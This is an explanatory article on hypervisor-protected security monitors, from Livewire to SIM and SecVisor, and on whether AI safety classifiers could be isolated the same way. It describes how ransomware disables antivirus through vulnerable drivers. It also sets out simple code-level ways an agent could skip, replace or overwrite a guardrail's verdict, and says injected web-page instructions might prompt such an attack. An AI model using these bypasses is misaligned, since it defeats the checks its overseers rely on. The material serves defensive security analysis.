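# Hypervisor-isolated security monitors and whether AI safety classifiers can be protected the same way

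## Monitors, privilege and the question about AI classifiers

A security monitor is a program that observes another system and detects or blocks violations of a policy. Antivirus programs, intrusion detection systems and the access checks inside an operating system are all monitors. Most monitors run on the same machine as the code they watch, so code that gains enough control of the machine can switch them off. Since 2003, researchers have used hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines, to protect monitors from this. A hypervisor can keep a monitor in memory that even a compromised operating system cannot alter.

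AI developers have their own kind of monitor, the safety classifier, which is a learned model that judges whether another model's inputs, outputs or actions are harmful. It often runs alongside the model it judges. Could a hypervisor protect a classifier the way it protects an antivirus program, and if so, would there be as much reason to trust the classifier?

### How an intruder turns off an antivirus program

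Suppose an intruder has administrator rights on an office computer and wants to encrypt its files for ransom. The computer has an antivirus program, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and every other program. The antivirus program would probably detect the encryption of thousands of files in a few minutes, so the intruder first installs a driver, a piece of code that extends the kernel, usually to operate a device. Windows loads the driver because it is a genuine product with a valid signature, but a flaw in the driver makes it carry out commands from any program that sends the right code. The intruder's tool sends that code with the name of the antivirus process, and the driver uses the kernel's authority to end the process. The intruder's tool then starts encrypting the files while the antivirus program is no longer running.

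Security companies call such a tool an "EDR killer", after endpoint detection and response, the corporate successor to antivirus software. They call this routine method "bring your own vulnerable driver". *EDR killers explained* (2026), a study by the security company ESET, counted almost 90 of these tools in active use by ransomware gangs. Of these, 54 abused a total of 35 different vulnerable drivers. The Qilin gang's version lists over 300 driver names from security vendors, according to MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026).

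Ransomware gangs use a separate tool to shut the monitor down because they rebuild their encryptors often and hiding each new build takes time, as ESET explains. The same tool works for every build. A few tools get the same result without touching the kernel. EDRSilencer blocks the traffic between the monitor and its server, and EDR-Freeze suspends the monitor's processes.

### Privilege, page tables and hypervisors

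One flawed driver is enough because all kernel-mode code, including drivers, shares a single address space. A processor running Windows switches between kernel mode and user mode, where applications run. Each application has a private address space, so it cannot modify another's data or access the memory reserved for the operating system. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* warns that a kernel-mode driver that writes to the wrong address can damage the data of another driver or of the operating system. An attacker who controls a driver can do the same damage on purpose.

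Page tables isolate applications from one another. The addresses a running program uses are virtual. Whenever the program reads or writes memory, the processor looks up the address in a page table, which maps it to a place in physical memory and records whether the program may read, write or execute what is there. The operating system keeps a separate table for each process, and a process cannot reach memory that has no entry in its table.

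On Intel's x86 processors, a register called CR3 holds the location of the page table in use. *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (Sharif, Lee and colleagues, 2009) notes that any code with kernel privilege can point CR3 at a different table. An attacker in the kernel can therefore change the read-only setting on the memory that holds an antivirus program's code.

A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system. According to *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015), computer scientists proposed the first hypervisors in the 1960s to divide up a mainframe, and cloud computing now depends on them. Each operating system runs as a guest in its own virtual machine, and the hypervisor has more privilege than any guest's kernel. Some hypervisors, such as Xen and Microsoft's Hyper-V, run directly on the hardware, while others, such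 as VirtualBox, run inside an ordinary operating system, which then also sits below the guest.

The hypervisor decides which real memory backs each page that a guest kernel treats as physical memory. In the systems that Sharif and colleagues worked with, it did this through shadow page tables. The guest kernel wrote its own tables as usual, but the processor used a second set that the hypervisor maintained. If the hypervisor leaves the monitor's memory out of that second set, no instruction in the guest can read or write the monitor, whatever its privilege inside the guest and whatever the guest's own tables contain. When guest code attempts an operation that the hypervisor has reserved for itself, the processor suspends the guest and passes control to the hypervisor. Intel calls this switch a VM exit, and each one takes time.

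In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) moved an intrusion detection system out of the machine it monitored and used the hypervisor to keep observing that machine. Bauman and colleagues count this as the first hypervisor-based monitor. Sharif and colleagues later moved the monitor back into the guest for speed, placing it in memory that the hypervisor protects.

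Ordinary computers now use the same idea. On most Windows 11 machines, the hypervisor by default hosts a second, secure kernel at a higher trust level than the main one. Microsoft's *Silicon assisted security* lists security software among the things this environment protects, and its *Virtualization Based Security System Resource Protections* says the hypervisor "must assume the Windows kernel could become compromised".

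### What a monitor has to guarantee

The standard account of what makes a monitor dependable is three decades older than Garfinkel and Rosenblum's design. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but one of them might write a program to alter the operating system and suspend its controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, an enforcement point that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what is allowed. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

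Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked, a property now known as complete mediation. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

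He then applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell HIS 635. Its hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But programs had to call the supervisor, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is treated as the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it a number of times.

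Anderson did not think break-in tests could replace analysis, either. A team that finds flaws may have missed others, and if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown.

One of the two designs Anderson recommended exploring was a control program that gives each user a separate virtual machine, as IBM's VM/370 did. This is a hypervisor, but he wanted it to separate users from one another and did not plan to run an antivirus program on top of it.

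The size requirement leads to a second idea, the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The definition in *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry from the US standards institute NIST, also includes firmware. The older *Glossary* of the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, adds that enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance.

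For the antivirus program on the office computer, the trusted computing base includes the whole kernel and every driver in it, including the flawed one the intruder brought. If the monitor runs behind a hypervisor instead, the base no longer includes the guest's kernel, only the hardware, the hypervisor, the monitor and whatever those depend on. This can make the base much smaller. Xen has less than a twelfth as many lines of code as the Linux kernel, by a count that Bauman and colleagues cite. But a flaw in the hypervisor can still put the monitor back within an attacker's reach.

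### What a safety classifier is and where it runs

A safety classifier, which many sources call a guardrail, is a monitor that watches an AI model or an agent (a model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line). It labels or scores material based on training examples, whereas a traditional antivirus program compares files with a list of known signatures.

Classifiers differ in what they read. One may check the user's prompt before the model processes it, or the model's response before the user receives it. With an agent, a classifier may read the tool calls, meaning the name of each tool and its arguments, such as a command to delete a folder. Or it may read the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt and producing an answer.

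This choice limits where the classifier can run. Prompts, responses and tool calls pass into or out of the model's runtime (the processes, memory and machines that execute the model), so a classifier that reads them can run anywhere along their path. Activations exist only inside the runtime, so to use them a developer must either run the classifier there or copy the activations out.

Safety checks for AI agents usually run close to the agent itself. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes how developers deploy them today. Classifiers such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard run in the same unprivileged part of the machine as the agent, as an extra model call for each request, and each check takes about a second. Guardrail libraries such as NeMo Guardrails are even closer, because the agent's own process loads them. Son lists three ways around a library of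 this kind. The agent's code can leave out the line that loads it, replace the checking function with one that returns the prompt unfiltered, or let the check run and then change the field "allowed" in the result to "True". None of these exploits a bug in the library, and each takes only a line or two of ordinary Python, whereas the intruder on the office computer needed a vulnerable driver.

Son describes agents whose host process runs its own safety checks, often on a developer's machine. Not every deployment works this way. A company that sells access to a model over a network can run the classifier on its own servers, where a customer's agent has no privileges to abuse.

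The attacker is different too. A rootkit, malware that hides in a kernel, is already code, whereas a language model produces text, which cannot overwrite memory until software acts on it. But once an agent can run shell commands, its output can execute as code with the agent's privileges, and that code can attack a classifier that has no more privilege than the agent. The model need not be malicious by design, since hidden instructions in a web page the agent reads while working may be enough to cause an attack.

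### Two things that "trusting a monitor" can mean

Bauman and colleagues write a security monitor as a function:

M(S, P) → {True, False}

M is the mechanism, S is the current state of the watched system, and P is the policy. The answer is True if S satisfies P. In an antivirus program, S is the content of memory and disk, P is the collection of virus signatures, and M compares the two. Malware that runs with the same privilege as the monitor can shut down M, edit the signatures in P, or supply a false S, for example by altering the logs that M reads.

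A hypervisor can put M and P out of the malware's reach, but that does not make the answer correct. "Trust" in a monitor conflates two properties, execution integrity and verdict reliability. Execution integrity is the assurance that the intended monitor ran, unmodified, on the intended input. Verdict reliability is how often the monitor's judgement is correct, including on inputs chosen to mislead it.

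Execution integrity and verdict reliability can fail independently. If a classifier correctly flags a command to delete a database but the agent's code changes the result to "allowed", only execution integrity has failed. The classifier could also pass that command without any interference, which would be a failure of verdict reliability alone.

Son's own system is an example of the second failure, because it made mistakes without any tampering. It places the check on tool calls inside an operating system kernel to keep the check out of the agent's reach. Son measured its F1 score at 0.789 on a test set of 37 dangerous and 64 harmless prompts. F1 combines missed dangers and false alarms into one figure, and a perfect score is 1.

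False input can break execution integrity or just lead to a wrong verdict. If a compromised agent shows the classifier one tool call and then sends another, execution integrity has failed because the classifier never saw the call it was meant to check. If the classifier saw the real call but its wording was misleading, the execution was sound and the verdict was wrong. Ransomware gangs mostly attack execution, because mass encryption is hard to hide from a monitor that is still working. An attacker facing a classifier might not make the same choice, since rewording a request takes very little effort.

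There are three views on whether a safety classifier can be trusted as much as a hypervisor-protected monitor. The first is that it can, because a classifier is a program, and whatever isolates an antivirus engine from a hostile kernel can isolate a classifier from a model's runtime. The second is that isolation protects the classifier's execution but not its verdict, because an attacker who cannot tamper with the classifier can still search for an input that it misjudges. The third is that a monitor outside the model has too little information, because prompts, responses and tool calls may not reveal what the model is doing. Hypervisors have a similar problem, called the "semantic gap", because they read raw memory while their policies are about files and processes.

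## How a hypervisor protects a monitor from the kernel it watches

Before 2003, intrusion detection systems ran either on the computer they watched or on the network outside it. A system on the computer could read every process and file, but an intruder who took over the computer could switch it off. A system on the network was much harder to attack, but it could examine only the computer's traffic, which left an intruder plenty of room to hide. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used a hypervisor to give the detection system a view inside the computer while protecting it from intruders there. Lares (2008) then let a monitor protected this way stop more kinds of event, and Secure In-VM Monitoring, or SIM (2009), made each check much faster.

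### A monitor outside the virtual machine

Garfinkel and Rosenblum called their technique virtual machine introspection and their prototype Livewire. Livewire relied on three hypervisor capabilities. Isolation means that software in one virtual machine cannot read or change software in another, or in the hypervisor. Inspection means that the hypervisor can read the guest's entire state, including its memory, processor registers and disks. Interposition means that the hypervisor can intercept certain guest operations. Hypervisors already do this for privileged instructions, so they needed only small changes to notify the monitor of events such as an attempt by the guest to write to a particular range of memory.

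Livewire ran a Linux guest on a Linux laptop using a modified copy of VMware Workstation. Its monitor ran as ordinary processes on the laptop's own operating system, out of the guest's reach.

From outside, though, a guest appears only as raw memory. Suppose the monitor has to check that nobody has altered the running copy of sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on a Linux machine. It first has to work out where sshd's code is in memory and which parts of it are on disk. Livewire did this with a library adapted from a tool for analysing crashed Linux kernels. The library uses a description of the guest kernel's data structures to turn raw memory into a list of running processes, but an attacker who rearranges those structures can feed it false data.

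Garfinkel and Rosenblum wrote six small policy modules in Python. Four of them check the guest at regular intervals:

- The signature detector scans all of memory for known malware.
- The integrity detector compares the code of running programs with known good copies.
- The raw socket detector looks for programs with low-level network access, which some backdoors need.
- The "lie detector" runs the guest's own commands to list its processes and compares the result with the list in kernel memory. If a process is missing from the guest's version, something in the guest is hiding it.

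The other two modules respond to events. One stops the guest from putting its network card into the mode that packet sniffers use to read other machines' traffic. The other, the memory access enforcer, makes the kernel's code and its system call table read-only. The table holds the address of the kernel routine that handles each kind of system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. Rootkits often replace these addresses with those of their own code. The hypervisor sets the read-only restriction, so even code in the guest's kernel cannot lift it.

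In tests with publicly available malware, the lie detector worked well against rootkits because they all hid processes. The memory access enforcer stopped three kernel rootkits from installing. Two, knark and adore, tried to change the system call table, and the third, SUCKIT, tried to change the table the processor uses to find interrupt handlers.

### Why scanning detects and interception prevents

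The lie detector could report a rootkit but could not have stopped it from installing. A module that checks the guest every few seconds finds only what is there at the time of the check. If an intruder encrypts a disk between two scans, the second scan finds encrypted files. An intruder who knows the schedule could also make a change and reverse it before the next scan. Livewire's signature detector did often find malware before anyone had run it, for example in the memory of the program downloading it, so Sharif and colleagues go slightly too far in writing that passive monitoring can only detect the remnants of an attack that has already succeeded. But finding malware this early depends on lucky timing and on already having a signature for it.

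To prevent an action, the monitor has to pause the guest before the action takes effect and keep it paused until there is a decision on whether to allow it. This is called synchronous interception. Under Livewire, when guest code tries to write to the system call table, the processor transfers control to the hypervisor before the write takes effect. The hypervisor suspends the whole virtual machine and notifies the monitor, and the guest stays suspended until the monitor sends a command to continue.

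Suspending the guest also helps when the monitor breaks. If Livewire's policy engine crashes while handling one of these events, the guest stays suspended and the write never happens. Engineers call this failing closed. An antivirus program inside the guest usually fails open, meaning that the rest of the system keeps running without it.

The guest has to wait whenever the hypervisor intercepts an event. Livewire avoided most of this delay by intercepting only events that are certain to be misuse, such as a write to memory that should never change. A healthy machine almost never produces such events, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum measured no slowdown from the two event-driven modules while nothing triggered them.

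An antivirus program also has to check common events that are usually harmless, such as a program starting or a file opening. The hardware doesn't distinguish these events from other activity. Starting a program involves a long series of ordinary processor instructions, none of which has to pass control to the hypervisor.

### Lares and protected hooks

Payne, Carbone and colleagues (2008) argued in *Lares* that moving a security tool into an isolated virtual machine "cripples" it, because it can no longer do active monitoring from there. They kept the tool in its separate virtual machine but placed hooks in the guest's kernel where events of interest happen. A hook is a change to the kernel's code or to one of its tables that diverts execution to a monitor just before such an event.

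When the guest's kernel reaches a hook, control passes to the hypervisor, which sends the event to the security tool in the other virtual machine. The guest waits until the tool has examined the event and responded, so the tool can block a program from starting. Because the tool has a whole virtual machine to run in, it can be as large and complex as a commercial antivirus engine.

The Lares prototype handled hooks from a Windows XP guest on the Xen hypervisor. Payne and colleagues measured 28 microseconds for a single hook in the best case. That delay is negligible for a program launch but far too long for system calls. If a busy guest made 50,000 system calls a second, the hooks alone would need 1.4 seconds of processing time every second.

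The processor spends most of this time switching from the guest to the hypervisor, then to the security tool's virtual machine, and back the same way. The tool also cannot read the guest's memory directly, so it often has to request access to a page through the hypervisor, which requires another switch.

### SIM's attacker and its four requirements

Monirul Sharif and Wenke Lee, who had worked on Lares, then worked on SIM, which avoids the switching by moving the monitor back into the guest, the same virtual machine as the attacker. Sharif and colleagues assume that the attacker, like the intruder with the vulnerable driver, runs with the highest privilege in the guest and can read, write or execute any memory that the hypervisor does not protect.

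They set four security requirements, which a monitor in a separate virtual machine can already meet:

- S1, isolation. The attacker cannot alter the monitor's code or its private data.
- S2, fixed entry points. Execution can enter the monitor only at the start of a handler, the routine that deals with one kind of event. Otherwise an attacker could jump into the middle of the monitor's code, past a check.
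- S3, matching hooks and handlers. A handler runs if and only if its hook fires. The "if" means that no hooked event goes unchecked. The "only if" means that an attacker cannot call a handler when there was no event.
- S4, unalterable behaviour. The attacker cannot change what the monitor does once it is running. The monitor must not take jump addresses from memory that the attacker can write to or call functions in the guest's kernel, and afterwards it must return to a place of its own choosing.

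Earlier ways of keeping a monitor in the guest failed at least one of these requirements or were too slow. A hypervisor can easily make the monitor's code read-only, but most monitors also need to update data, such as a log of recent events. If the hypervisor makes that data read-only too, it has to intercept every write and check whether it came from the monitor or the attacker.

### A one-way view of memory

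SIM runs the monitor in the same virtual machine as the guest's kernel but gives the monitor its own page table. The processor uses one table while the kernel runs and the other while the monitor runs, and the two tables give different access to the same memory.

| Memory | While the kernel runs | While the monitor runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code | Read, execute | Read, write |
| Kernel data | Read, write, execute | Read, write |
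| Entry and exit gates | Read, execute | Execute (exit gates also write) |
| Monitor's code and data | No entry | Available to the monitor |

The monitor can read the kernel's memory, but the kernel cannot read the monitor's, because only the monitor's table includes both. The monitor reads the kernel's data as fast as the kernel can, without calling the hypervisor. The kernel's code is not executable while the monitor's table is in use, so the monitor cannot run the attacker's code.

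An attacker with kernel privilege can rewrite the guest's page tables, but can't gain access to the monitor by adding the missing entry. The processor uses the hypervisor's shadow tables, and the hypervisor checks each guest entry before copying it there. The hypervisor also keeps the monitor in real memory that has no guest physical address, so the attacker has no address to put in the entry. If guest code tries to write to the addresses that SIM has reserved, the hypervisor skips the instruction, though the write appears to the attacker to have worked.

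To switch between the tables, code in the guest has to change CR3, the register that holds the location of the current page table. Normally this causes a VM exit, the delay that SIM is meant to avoid. But Intel's virtualization hardware lets the hypervisor keep a short list of approved values, up to four on the processors that Sharif and colleagues discuss, and the guest can load any of these into CR3 without a VM exit. SIM puts the locations of the monitor's table and the current process's table on the list.

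### One event, step by step

Sharif and colleagues built a monitor that lets a Windows guest start only the programs on an approved list. When a user opens a program, the monitor checks it against that list.

1. Windows makes the system call that always comes before a new process. The hook diverts execution to an entry gate, a short piece of code that belongs to this hook alone. The hypervisor keeps the gate read-only. This step serves the "if" half of S3, because the event cannot go ahead without the handler.
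2. The gate's first instruction turns interrupts off. An interrupt is a signal, often from a device, that makes the processor drop its current task and run other code. With interrupts off, nothing else in the guest can divert the processor before the monitor has finished (S4).
3. The gate saves the contents of the registers and loads CR3 with the location of the monitor's page table. The monitor's memory is now available. It was out of reach until this point (S1), and the gates are the only pages that are executable under both tables, so there is no other way in (S2).
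4. The gate turns interrupts off again, in case an attacker jumped into the gate just after its first instruction.
5. The gate switches to a new stack, the area of memory where running code keeps its temporary values. If the monitor went on using the kernel's stack, an attacker could set the stack's address so that the monitor overwrote its own data. The new stack is in the monitor's protected memory and so preserves S1 and S4.
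6. A checking routine makes sure that the hook really fired. All kernel code can see the entry gate, so an attacker could jump to it at any time. But the processor keeps a record of its last few branches, or jumps, including where each one came from. The routine looks up the jump that led to the gate and confirms that it came from the right hook. This is the "only if" half of S3. Guest code can read the record, but the hypervisor intercepts any attempt to write to it.
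7. The handler runs. It finds the name of the program and compares it with the approved list. It does all of this with its own code and calls nothing in the kernel (S4).
8. The exit gate goes back to the kernel's stack and page table, turns interrupts on and jumps to an address that the monitor has chosen (S4). If the program is on the list, Windows carries on with the system call. If not, the call fails and the program does not start.

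The hypervisor sets up the page tables, the gates and the list of CR3 values in advance, and the processor enforces them. The hypervisor is therefore involved in these steps only if someone breaks the rules.

An attacker can read the entry gate and learn the location of the monitor's page table. Loading that location into CR3 from the attacker's own code does not help, because the processor switches tables at once and the attacker's next instruction is no longer executable. Sharif and colleagues also considered an attacker who puts the CR3 instruction at the end of a page, so that the processor continues into the monitor's code at the next address. SIM prevents this by ensuring that the page before any executable monitor page is not executable.

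Step 7 is difficult because an attacker may have altered the Windows function that returns the program's name. The handler instead has to follow the kernel's data structures from the current thread to the process to the file, just as a monitor in another virtual machine would. If Windows has moved some of that data to disk, only the untrusted kernel can bring it back, and the prototype could not handle this case. Sharif and colleagues suggest that the hook could read the data first, while the kernel is still running, so that it is in memory when the monitor needs it.

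They based their case for S1 to S4 on SIM's design. They reported no attempts to break into SIM, and their experiments measured only its speed.

### How much faster SIM is

Sharif and colleagues tested SIM on an Intel Core 2 Quad Q6600 processor. The hypervisor was KVM, which is part of Linux, and the guest was Windows XP with Service Pack 2. For comparison, they wrote a second monitor that ran in a separate virtual machine, as in Lares.

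| Test | Monitor in a separate virtual machine | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a handler that does nothing | 5.055 microseconds | 0.469 microseconds |
| Overhead of the process-creation monitor | 690.5% | 13.7% |
| Average overhead of tracing every system call | 46.10% | 4.15% |

For process creation, the baseline, a traditional monitor in the guest with no protection, took 3.487 microseconds. SIM took 3.967 microseconds, and the monitor in a separate virtual machine took 28.039. These times give an overhead of 704% for the separate machine, slightly more than the published figure. Most of the gap between SIM and the separate machine arises when the handler reads kernel data. The outside monitor had to call the hypervisor repeatedly to access the guest's memory, while SIM could read it directly.

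The system-call slowdowns are measured against a guest with no monitor. The average covers seven tests from a commercial benchmark suite, and the results vary widely because some tasks make many more system calls than others. Text editing slowed by 128.84% with the outside monitor and 9.64% with SIM, while file decryption slowed by 2.53% and 0.45%. The monitor in this test only recorded the calls, so a real one, which would also make decisions about them, would slow the guest more. Sharif and colleagues expected SIM's advantage to grow in that case, since a fuller check would have to read more of the guest's memory.

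SIM helps most when checks are frequent and short, because the switching time hardly matters if the monitor takes long to reach each decision. Son measured a safety classifier's check at about a second, roughly 200,000 times as long as the slower of the two switches that Sharif and colleagues timed. A classifier this slow could run in a separate virtual machine without the switching adding a noticeable delay.

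### Keeping unapproved code out of the kernel

The designs so far keep the monitor out of reach even of an attacker who controls the guest's kernel, but they still depend on some things inside that kernel, above all the hooks. In SIM's process-creation test, the hook was a changed entry in the table of Windows system calls. An attacker who changed the entry back would stop the monitor from receiving the event without touching the monitor itself. Sharif and colleagues assume that the hypervisor can write-protect the places where the hooks are.

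A hypervisor can go further and stop an attacker from running any new code in the kernel. *SecVisor* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2007) describes three ways for such code to get in. An attacker with enough privilege can load a kernel module, the Linux equivalent of a driver. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the kernel, for example by sending it more data than it has reserved space for. Finally, a hardware device can write to memory without going through the processor.

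SecVisor is a small hypervisor that stops unapproved code from running in the kernel, though it does not stop that code from getting into memory. It holds a list of cryptographic hashes of approved code, which are short fingerprints that change if even one byte of the code changes. When Linux starts or loads a module, SecVisor computes the hash of the new code and approves it only if the hash is on the list. It then sets the permissions on each page of memory so that a page can be writable or executable in kernel mode, but never both (a rule often written W⊕X). Approved code is executable, so nothing in the guest can modify it. Everything else the kernel can reach is not executable, including anything an attacker writes there. If the kernel tries to run unapproved code, the processor raises an exception and SecVisor shuts the kernel down. SecVisor uses a separate processor feature to block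 hardware devices from writing to approved code.

User programs must be executable when they run but must never run with the kernel's privilege, so SecVisor makes only the program's memory or the kernel's code executable at any one time. While a program is running, the kernel's code is not executable, so any call into the kernel causes an exception. SecVisor then makes the kernel's approved code executable and the program's memory non-executable, and it reverses this when control returns to the program. It also ensures that every entry into the kernel starts in approved code and that the processor gives up the kernel's privilege on every exit.

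This switching makes SecVisor slow at some tasks. On an AMD machine running Linux, the simplest system call took 25.6 microseconds instead of 0.10. Programs that mostly compute slowed down much less. In a set of 12 standard benchmarks, 11 ran 6% to 10% slower than on ordinary Linux, but the twelfth, the compiler gcc, took almost twice as long.

SecVisor does well on Anderson's third requirement, that a reference monitor should be small enough to analyse completely. Seshadri and colleagues counted 1,739 lines of runtime code, excluding the hashing code, compared with about 4.3 million lines in the Linux kernel. The kernel can make only two kinds of request to SecVisor. They thought SecVisor was small enough to verify formally, but they had not done so, and they assumed in their argument that it had no vulnerabilities.

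W⊕X is hard to apply in practice because real kernels put code and data on the same page. Riley, Jiang and Xu found an example in Fedora Linux, which they describe in *Guest-Transparent Prevention of Kernel Rootkits with VMM-Based Memory Shadowing*. The end of the kernel's code and the start of its system call table were less than 7 kilobytes apart, on the same 2-megabyte page. The kernel has to execute one part of that page and write to another, but W⊕X doesn't allow both on one page. SecVisor avoids this problem by changing the kernel's layout, which is possible for Linux but not for Windows, whose source code is closed.

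NICKLE leaves the kernel unmodified and keeps a second copy of the kernel's code in shadow memory, which the hypervisor sets aside and the guest cannot access. When the kernel starts or loads a module, NICKLE checks the code's hash and, if it is correct, copies the code to the shadow memory. Whenever the processor fetches an instruction in kernel mode, the hypervisor takes it from the shadow memory, while ordinary reads and writes still go to normal memory. The kernel therefore never executes code that an attacker writes to normal memory, even on a page that mixes code and data.

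Riley and colleagues tested NICKLE against 23 real rootkits, 16 for Linux and 7 for Windows. It stopped all of them from running their code in the kernel, although it did not affect the part of one Windows rootkit that ran outside the kernel. When NICKLE replaced the rootkit's instructions with zeros, Linux ended the offending process, but Windows crashed. When it supplied an instruction to return an error code instead, both systems treated the rootkit as a driver or module that had failed to load, and kept running. NICKLE slowed a general benchmark by 1.01% on one hypervisor and 5.45% on another, but a web server on the second hypervisor handled 19% fewer requests.

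The Windows version of NICKLE is less complete. Riley and colleagues did not know exactly when Windows loads legitimate kernel code, so an administrator has to choose a moment when all of it is in memory. NICKLE then approves whatever is there, including any rootkit already present.

SecVisor and NICKLE control which code may run in the kernel, but not what approved code does. Riley and colleagues point out that an attacker can take over the kernel's stack and string together pieces of existing code to do something no programmer intended. They considered this threat limited because it leaves no permanent code for the rest of the kernel to call, and they cite a survey in which 96% of rootkits needed permanent changes to code. But the ransomware gangs' method needs no new kernel code except the vulnerable driver, which is a genuine product whose hash an administrator might well have put on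 the approved list. SecVisor or NICKLE would then let the driver load, and it would end the antivirus process on the attacker's command. The driver could not reach an antivirus engine in SIM's protected memory or in another virtual machine.

### Protecting the kernel's own hooks

Rootkits can also take control by changing data. A kernel holds many pointers to functions, such as the one that lists the files in a folder. These pointers are also known as hooks, because a rootkit can attach to them. For example, a rootkit can replace the pointer to the file-listing function with the address of another function that leaves the rootkit's own files out of the results.

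A hypervisor could make these pointers read-only, as Livewire did for the system call table. But that table is in one place, while there are thousands of other hooks. *Countering Kernel Rootkits with Lightweight Hook Protection*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, explains that these hooks are scattered through the kernel's memory, often next to data that the kernel changes all the time. A hook takes up only a few bytes, but the hardware can protect only whole pages. If the hypervisor made every page with a hook read-only, it would have to intervene each time the kernel changed anything else on those pages. The paper calls this the "protection granularity gap".

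Their system, HookSafe, moved almost 5,900 hooks from 41 pages to one central location, where the hypervisor could protect them without affecting other data (The Register, 2009). A thin layer of code redirects the kernel to the new location whenever it uses a hook. The researchers tested HookSafe against nine Linux rootkits. Seven failed to install, and the other two installed but could not hide.

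HookSafe protects only the hooks on its list, and the list comes from observing a running kernel to see which code uses each hook. Linux Pro Magazine's *HookSafe Protects Kernel from Rootkits* reports that the researchers acknowledged this method could miss some uses and leave gaps. An administrator must also specify in advance which hooks to protect.

The rootkit researcher Greg Hoglund said in Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Hypervisor-Based Tool For Blocking Rootkits* that existing rootkits could already get past HookSafe, because there are "simply too many places" where a rootkit can gain control. Xuxian Jiang, who worked on both HookSafe and NICKLE, replied that a rootkit that cannot hijack a hook cannot hide, and that hiding is what makes it a rootkit. Jiang's reply holds only for hooks on HookSafe's list, and Hoglund's objection was that no list would cover every place. Nine rootkits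 are too few to settle the disagreement, particularly since none was designed with HookSafe in mind. Even so, a rootkit that installs but cannot hide is much easier for a monitor to find.

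## What the protection assumes and how it fails

Livewire, SIM and SecVisor withstand an attacker who controls the guest's kernel if five assumptions are true: the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw, the machine starts clean, the processor works as its manual describes, no device writes to protected memory, and no side channel leaks useful information to the attacker. Attackers and researchers have broken several of these assumptions since 2024.

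### Five assumptions

The hypervisor has to be correct because nothing else enforces the boundary. A single bad page-table entry could expose the monitor's memory if SIM's hypervisor allowed it. Sharif and colleagues built SIM on KVM, which runs inside a Linux kernel, so their trusted computing base included that whole kernel.

SIM also assumes that the guest is uncompromised during setup. After a clean boot, a Windows driver loads the monitor into the guest's ordinary memory, then gives the hypervisor the locations of the monitor's code and the hooks, and the addresses where execution should go after each check. A rootkit already running could change any of these, and the hypervisor would then protect the attacker's code instead of the monitor's.

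*SoK*, a 2014 survey of hypervisor-based monitoring by Jain, Baig and colleagues, found this dependence throughout the field. Systems that stop changes to kernel code assume the code was benign to begin with. Systems that protect the kernel's function pointers usually also rely on an administrator to identify trustworthy kernel modules.

SIM also relies on write-protected kernel code, but this does not protect every hook. In the test that traced system calls, the hook was in the processor register that holds the address where system calls enter the kernel. A finished product would need the hypervisor to intercept changes to that register too.

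When SIM's monitor tries to read memory that Windows has moved to disk, the prototype skips the instruction and continues as if the read had worked. The monitor then runs without the data it needs. This is more serious than a missing feature because it violates execution integrity, even though nobody has modified the monitor.

Jain and colleagues point out that page-level protection cannot detect when a device such as a network card writes directly to memory. To stop these writes, the hypervisor has to set up separate hardware, usually called an IOMMU, that limits which memory each device can reach.

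A side channel is an unintended effect of a computation, such as the time it takes, that reveals something about the data involved. Side channels let an attacker read data but not change it, so they do little direct harm to a monitor unless it holds secrets, such as a cryptographic key or a list of what it looks for. Jain and colleagues describe how a rootkit could also use a side channel to hide from a scan. A monitor that scans a lot of guest memory slows down other programs' memory accesses, and a rootkit that notices the slowdown could undo its changes until the scan is over.

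### What line counts and flaw counts are worth

People usually trust a hypervisor more than a kernel because a hypervisor is much smaller. Jain and colleagues counted 0.50 million lines of code in Xen 4.4 and 12.01 million in Linux 3.13.5. By their count, Xen had 24 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws) from January 2006 to March 2014, and Linux had 903. That is roughly 48 flaws per million lines for Xen and 75 for Linux, so most of Xen's advantage came from having less code.

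These figures are out of date, and newer ones depend heavily on the counting method. *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026) gives a total of over 43 million lines for Linux 7.2. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026) counted 19.2 million lines of C in Linux 6.19, excluding blank lines and comments. Counts of Xen vary even more. In the xen-devel thread *XEN Hypervisor Lines Of Code* (2008), a developer responded to a published figure of 300,000 lines by counting about 200,000 without rarely built parts, or 150,000 if header files were also excluded. Edera, which sells a Xen-based product, gives 79,161 lines for Xen and 18.3 million for Linux in an undated post.

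Xen is far smaller than Linux by any of these counts, but the counts leave out code that Xen needs. Xen has few device drivers of its own and relies on a privileged virtual machine, called dom0, that usually runs Linux. An attacker who takes over dom0 may not need a flaw in Xen. Edera estimated that Xen was 99.6% smaller than Linux, the base of KVM, when it counted only lines of source code. When it counted compiled code and added the drivers and the guest operating system, the reduction was 66%.

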